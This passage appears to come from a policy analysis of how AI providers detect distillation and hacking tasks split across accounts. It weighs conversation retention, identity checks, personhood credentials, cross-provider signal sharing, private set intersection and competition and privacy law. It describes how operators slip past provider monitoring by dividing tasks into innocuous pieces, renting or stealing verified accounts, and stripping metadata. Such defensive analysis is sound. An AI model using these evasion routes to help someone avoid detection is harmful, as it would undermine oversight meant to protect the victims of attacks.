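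People may also stop asking questions if they think they are being watched. Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that traffic to Wikipedia articles about terrorism fell abruptly after the June 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. His study concerned government surveillance and an encyclopedia, so the effect on AI users could be smaller, or larger if they confide more in a chatbot. AI users also have some reason to worry about the authorities. *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* (Apostol, 2025) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that it may pass conversations to the police after human review if a user threatens to harm others.

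Stored conversations can also be used for purposes nobody intended when the provider collected them. In 2025, a court hearing the New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect zero-retention customers, because it had never stored their data. Privacy advocates can also argue that the most determined attackers will move to open models, leaving mostly ordinary customers under surveillance.

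The providers' best argument is that they can see some harm only by comparing requests. A provider that reads one session at a time may have to refuse many innocent people to stop one split task, and looking across accounts might let it refuse fewer. The victims have privacy interests too. One hacker in the Cisco Talos study took data from 54 hosts, whose owners may never have agreed to any AI company's terms. Monitoring also protects customers whose credentials have been stolen.

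According to DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic wrote in an August risk report that its retention rule would be unpopular with customers and could hurt its business if rivals did not adopt it. Adopting the rule anyway is some evidence that Anthropic considers the safety benefit real, but it doesn't show how large the benefit is.

Much of the disagreement depends on how many more campaigns a provider catches by keeping everyone's text for 30 days. Neither company appears to have published a figure. They could estimate it by rerunning detection on the records of campaigns they have already caught, first with only payment and connection data, then with a day, a week, and 30 days of text. If they caught nearly as many with a week of text as with 30 days, the longer period would be hard to justify under European law. The estimate would leave out campaigns the provider never caught, some of which may have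 lasted longer than 30 days.

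## Verifying customers and sharing signals between providers

Even if a provider keeps its records indefinitely, it can't use them to link accounts that leave no common trace or to see what an operator asked another company. Providers can respond by making it harder to obtain accounts in large numbers and by comparing evidence with one another.

### What an extra account costs

Many services ask new customers for a phone number and a payment card. In December 2025, researchers at the University of Cambridge reported that sellers charged about $0.26 to get a fake account past a phone check in the United States, and about $0.10 in Britain. Getting past checks of identity documents or company registrations should cost more. The table compares the American price with two invented prices.

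| Cost per account | Copying campaign with 25,000 accounts | Task split among six accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.26 | $6,500 | $1.56 |
| $50 | $1.25 million | $300 |
| $1,000 | $25 million | $6,000 |

At $50 per account, a campaign like Alibaba's, with 28.8 million exchanges by the June count, would cost about four cents more per exchange. A distiller would notice the increase but might still pay it. Someone who wants to steal a bank's data would hardly care about $300.

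Limiting how many accounts each person can open could make it harder to split a task across accounts. When OpenAI began asking some API customers for government ID in 2025, it let each ID verify only one organisation every 90 days. An operator who wanted to verify six organisations within that period would need IDs from six people. If the limit worked perfectly, the operator would have to send every part of the task from one account, and a monitor with access to that account's history could examine the parts together.

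Verified customers can weaken the limit by renting out their accounts, because the provider then knows only the account holder's name. Stolen accounts have already passed the checks, so the French-speaking hacker who used stolen API keys for a month would have faced no new check. Providers could ask for verification again when an account's location or type of work changes abruptly, though this would also affect honest customers who travel or change jobs.

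Identity checks also exclude people. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that about 850 million people had no official ID, and others have good reasons not to show theirs. Suppose a provider has a million honest customers and 100 malicious accounts. If a check stops 90 of the malicious accounts but 2 percent of honest customers can't or won't pass it, the provider loses 20,000 honest customers, or about 220 for each malicious account it stops. If only the 1 percent of customers who want a sensitive capability have to pass the check, the provider loses about 200 honest customers.

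### Trusted access for security and biology

Several companies now restrict their most sensitive capabilities in this way. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets customers use its models for defensive security work with fewer refusals. Individuals can verify their identity, and companies can apply for a whole team. OpenAI also announced a special access programme with GPT-5 in August 2025, which offers a less restricted model to vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences.

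Anthropic considered its Mythos model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Urwin (2026), in *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*, reports that Anthropic planned to release it only to partners in Project Glasswing, which include Apple, Nvidia and Google. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026).

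These schemes can reduce false alarms, because a verified security tester is less likely to be an intruder. But restricting a capability stops a divided task only if at least one piece visibly needs that capability. If every piece looks like ordinary programming, an operator can send them all from ordinary accounts without applying for access. Restricting the whole model prevents this, because every request then requires membership, but it also keeps out nearly everyone with a legitimate use for the model.

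Restricting a model's release may also delay distillation. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable, which Anthropic released more widely than Mythos. Just Security points out that if several American companies have comparable models, a distiller needs access to only one of them, so restrictions by a single company can't achieve much.

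### Credentials that prove one person has one account

A provider could enforce a limit per person without learning who the person is. In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed personhood credentials, which an issuer such as a government office would give to each person only once. One possible design works as follows:

1. The issuer checks that the applicant is a real person without an existing credential, then signs a secret number stored on the person's phone.
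2. When the person signs up with an AI provider, the phone combines the secret with the provider's name to produce a pseudonym.
3. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the provider that the pseudonym comes from a validly signed secret without revealing the secret.

If the same person tries to open a second account with that provider, the phone produces the same pseudonym, and the provider can refuse. Bans last for the same reason. The phone produces a different pseudonym for each provider, so two companies can't use it to track the person.

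That protection also makes misuse harder to detect. Someone with one credential could open an account at each of six providers, and the companies could not use the credentials to link those accounts. People could also rent out their credentials, and if a provider accepts credentials from five issuers, one person may be able to get one from each. The scheme suits individuals better than businesses, which often have good reasons to need many accounts or keys.

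### Which signals the companies could compare

In their advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI call for correlating activity across model providers, cloud platforms and API aggregators (services that give customers access to many companies' models). SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises the warning signs in the document:

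- several accounts with similar registration and payment details
- frequent switching between models
- thousands to millions of queries on one topic
- related timing and behaviour across a pool of accounts

The agencies also found that distillers' software automatically strips identifying metadata from requests, which would remove some of the traces a provider normally compares. The listed signs are of bulk copying, so a task split into six requests may show none of them unless the accounts used share payment or registration details.

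Different companies hold different parts of the evidence. CNAS's June report explains, for example, that Amazon promises customers who use Claude through Bedrock not to share their inputs or the model's outputs with the model's developer. Aggregators may also know who a customer is when the developer can't tell. CNAS therefore wants cloud companies and aggregators to join AI developers in a forum to share warning signs in real time.

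| What a company could share | What it might reveal elsewhere | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account indicators, such as a card or network address | Accounts with the same owner or supplier | Honest people use several AI services |
| Prompt patterns, such as a fixed template | The same software at work on other accounts | Small changes defeat exact matching |
| Behaviour summaries, such as a sudden move to a new model | A similar campaign with new accounts | Many innocent customers may fit the description |

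Descriptions of misuse techniques may be the most useful thing for providers to share. If one provider explains how distillers extract its model's hidden reasoning, another can search its own records for similar attempts without learning anything about the first provider's customers. The description also remains useful after the distillers replace their accounts. It wouldn't help much when someone divides a task into ordinary requests. To detect that, providers would need to compare rare details, such as a target's server address.

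### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share

The main existing channel for sharing signals between providers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement the members signed in March 2025, which covers vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as suspected attackers, and dangerous capabilities. By February 2026 the members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the forum's *Progress Update*. The forum planned a trial with non-member companies.

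A shared jailbreak helps a provider test its own model but doesn't show which accounts belong together. It is less clear whether the companies also exchange evidence about distillation. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Form United Front to Block Chinese AI Free Riding* says the three firms are swapping data to detect it, citing a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. But Just Security quotes testimony by the forum's director, Chris Meserole, that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it.

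Both claims could be true if the companies exchange general descriptions but not lists of accounts. Meserole's testimony is the better evidence, although the forum has an interest in clearer legal protection. No public evidence shows that the companies routinely match suspicious accounts across their services.

CNAS suggests extending the forum to companies such as xAI and the aggregator OpenRouter. It also wants the NSA to tell providers who is behind particular resellers and servers. A provider that knows two resellers belong to one business can look for campaigns that use both.

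### How to compare lists without revealing them

CNAS proposes that members exchange hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a piece of data. Matching hashes from two companies would suggest that the same campaign had reached both. Hashes hide long, unpredictable text well, but not data with few possible values. IPv4 network addresses, the older but still common type, have only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a recipient could hash them all and look up which ones another company had shared.

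Private set intersection lets two providers find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. In one common method, each provider turns its entries into numbers, raises them to a secret power and sends the results to the other, which raises them to its own secret power. The order of the powers makes no difference, so an entry on both lists ends up as the same number.

In a toy version, every result is the remainder after division by 23. Provider A's secret power is 3 and provider B's is 5. Each provider has two payment cards on its list, and one card is on both lists.

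| Card | Starting number | After the first secret power | After both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared card, from A's list | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| A's other card | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shared card, from B's list | 2 | 9 | 16 |
| B's other card | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The two 16s show the match. Anyone could work out the secrets in this example, but real systems use numbers so large that no known method can do so in a reasonable time.

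Private set intersection protects entries that don't match, but a match may still expose an innocent person. Suppose two providers have 100,000 honest customers in common. Comparing their full customer lists would reveal all 100,000. If each provider submits only the accounts its monitor has flagged, each monitor wrongly flags 0.1 percent of these customers, and the two monitors' errors are independent, the expected number of innocent matches is 0.1. But the errors probably aren't independent, because a security tester's work looks suspicious at both companies. If each of the roughly 100 customers wrongly flagged by one provider has a 20 percent chance of being flagged by the other, about 20 innocent people will match.

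Submitting only flagged accounts also limits what the providers can find. If an operator splits a task between two providers and neither considers its share suspicious, neither list will contain the operator's accounts. A provider could cheat by submitting a long list of guessed phone numbers to learn which ones belong to its rival's customers. The rules would need to limit the lists' length and require providers to record a reason for each entry.

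### Why exact matching fails on reworded text

Changing a single character in a prompt completely changes its ordinary hash, and private set intersection also fails to match prompts that differ even slightly. A shared fingerprint of a distiller's template therefore stops matching as soon as someone rewords the template.

Companies could instead compute short codes from embeddings, provided they all use the same embedding model. One method draws random planes through the embedding space and records which side of each plane a text's embedding falls on. If the angle between two embeddings is θ degrees, they fall on the same side of a random plane with probability 1 − θ / 180. The table shows the chance that two texts match on at least one of 20 codes, each made from 16 planes.

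| Pair of texts | Cosine similarity | Chance of a match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two wordings of one prompt | 0.9 | 83% |
| Two pieces of a divided task | 0.3 | 0.5% |
| Unrelated requests | 0 | 0.03% |

These similarities are assumed, but they illustrate why the codes suit copying campaigns much better than divided tasks. Even a 0.03 percent error rate is too high for comparing all traffic. If two companies each submitted a million unrelated requests, about 300 million pairs would match by chance. The companies would have to compare only suspicious requests, or look for many matches between the same groups of accounts. The codes also reveal something about each text's meaning, so they protect privacy less than ordinary hashes.

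### Competition and privacy law

American competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and companies' lawyers worry that joint action against distillers could look like such an agreement. Cybersecurity companies had the same worry. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of threat information should not raise antitrust concerns, and in 2015 Congress passed a law protecting such sharing. CNAS wants similar guidance on sharing signs of distillation, but Just Security argues that guidance alone would not protect companies from private lawsuits or claims under state law.

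The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in July 2026, would exempt companies that share information in good faith to address certain AI risks. These include distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that seriously threatens national security, and substantial help with biological or offensive cyber weapons. Companies would have to prove that security was their only purpose, and could not share prices or costs. Just Security published an article supporting the bill by members of an institute that advised its sponsors.

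More controversially, the bill would also let companies agree to delay new models after notifying the Justice Department. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators tried to attach an exemption to defence legislation. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have sought a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration seems to object to that request more than to signal sharing, since it promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation. Congress might find it easier to pass the sharing provisions separately.

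SecureWorld notes that the agencies' advisory doesn't say who should organise the exchange. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a separate bill that would involve the standards agency NIST, but guidance on distillation would not by itself create a working exchange of signals.

An exemption from competition law would not settle the privacy questions. The Stored Communications Act restricts what providers may disclose about customers, and is stricter about the content of messages than about account records. It makes an exception for disclosures that protect the provider's own rights or property. That exception fits distillation, where the provider is the victim, better than a hacking job split across accounts, where the victim is someone else. CNAS considers hashed prompts to be non-content signals, but says it is unsettled how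 the law applies to sharing them.

European data-protection law would also cover signals that identify people. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2025 that coded data may not be personal for a recipient who cannot identify anyone from it. But a provider that finds a match can usually identify the person, because that person is also its customer.

### Whether sharing worked against disinformation

Social media companies have shared signals for years, with some success. In 2020, the FBI told Facebook and Twitter about Peace Data, a fake news site linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency. Facebook removed 13 accounts and two pages, and Twitter suspended five accounts. The small network had left evidence outside both platforms, and one tip was enough to start an investigation. AI companies have had similar success. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to investigate one of the influence operations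 in its September report.

CNAS bases its model for hash sharing on the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members exchange digital fingerprints of terrorist content. These fingerprints are used to find copies of known material, and image matching can tolerate small changes such as resizing. But when a task is split across accounts or queries, there may be no copies to match, and much of the evidence is in private conversations that other companies cannot inspect.

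These cases show that sharing can help, but not how many campaigns a company would miss without it. The number of hashes in a database doesn't measure this either. Fraud researchers have the same difficulty. The Aspen Institute's *Scaling Scam Prevention Through Shared Intelligence* concludes that exchanges of scam signals need better measures of whether they work.

AI companies could use less urgent cases to test whether sharing indicators helps recipients find related accounts. They would share a random half of the indicators immediately and the rest a week later, then compare how many accounts related to each half the recipients found during that week. They should report the results for divided tasks separately from those for distillation.
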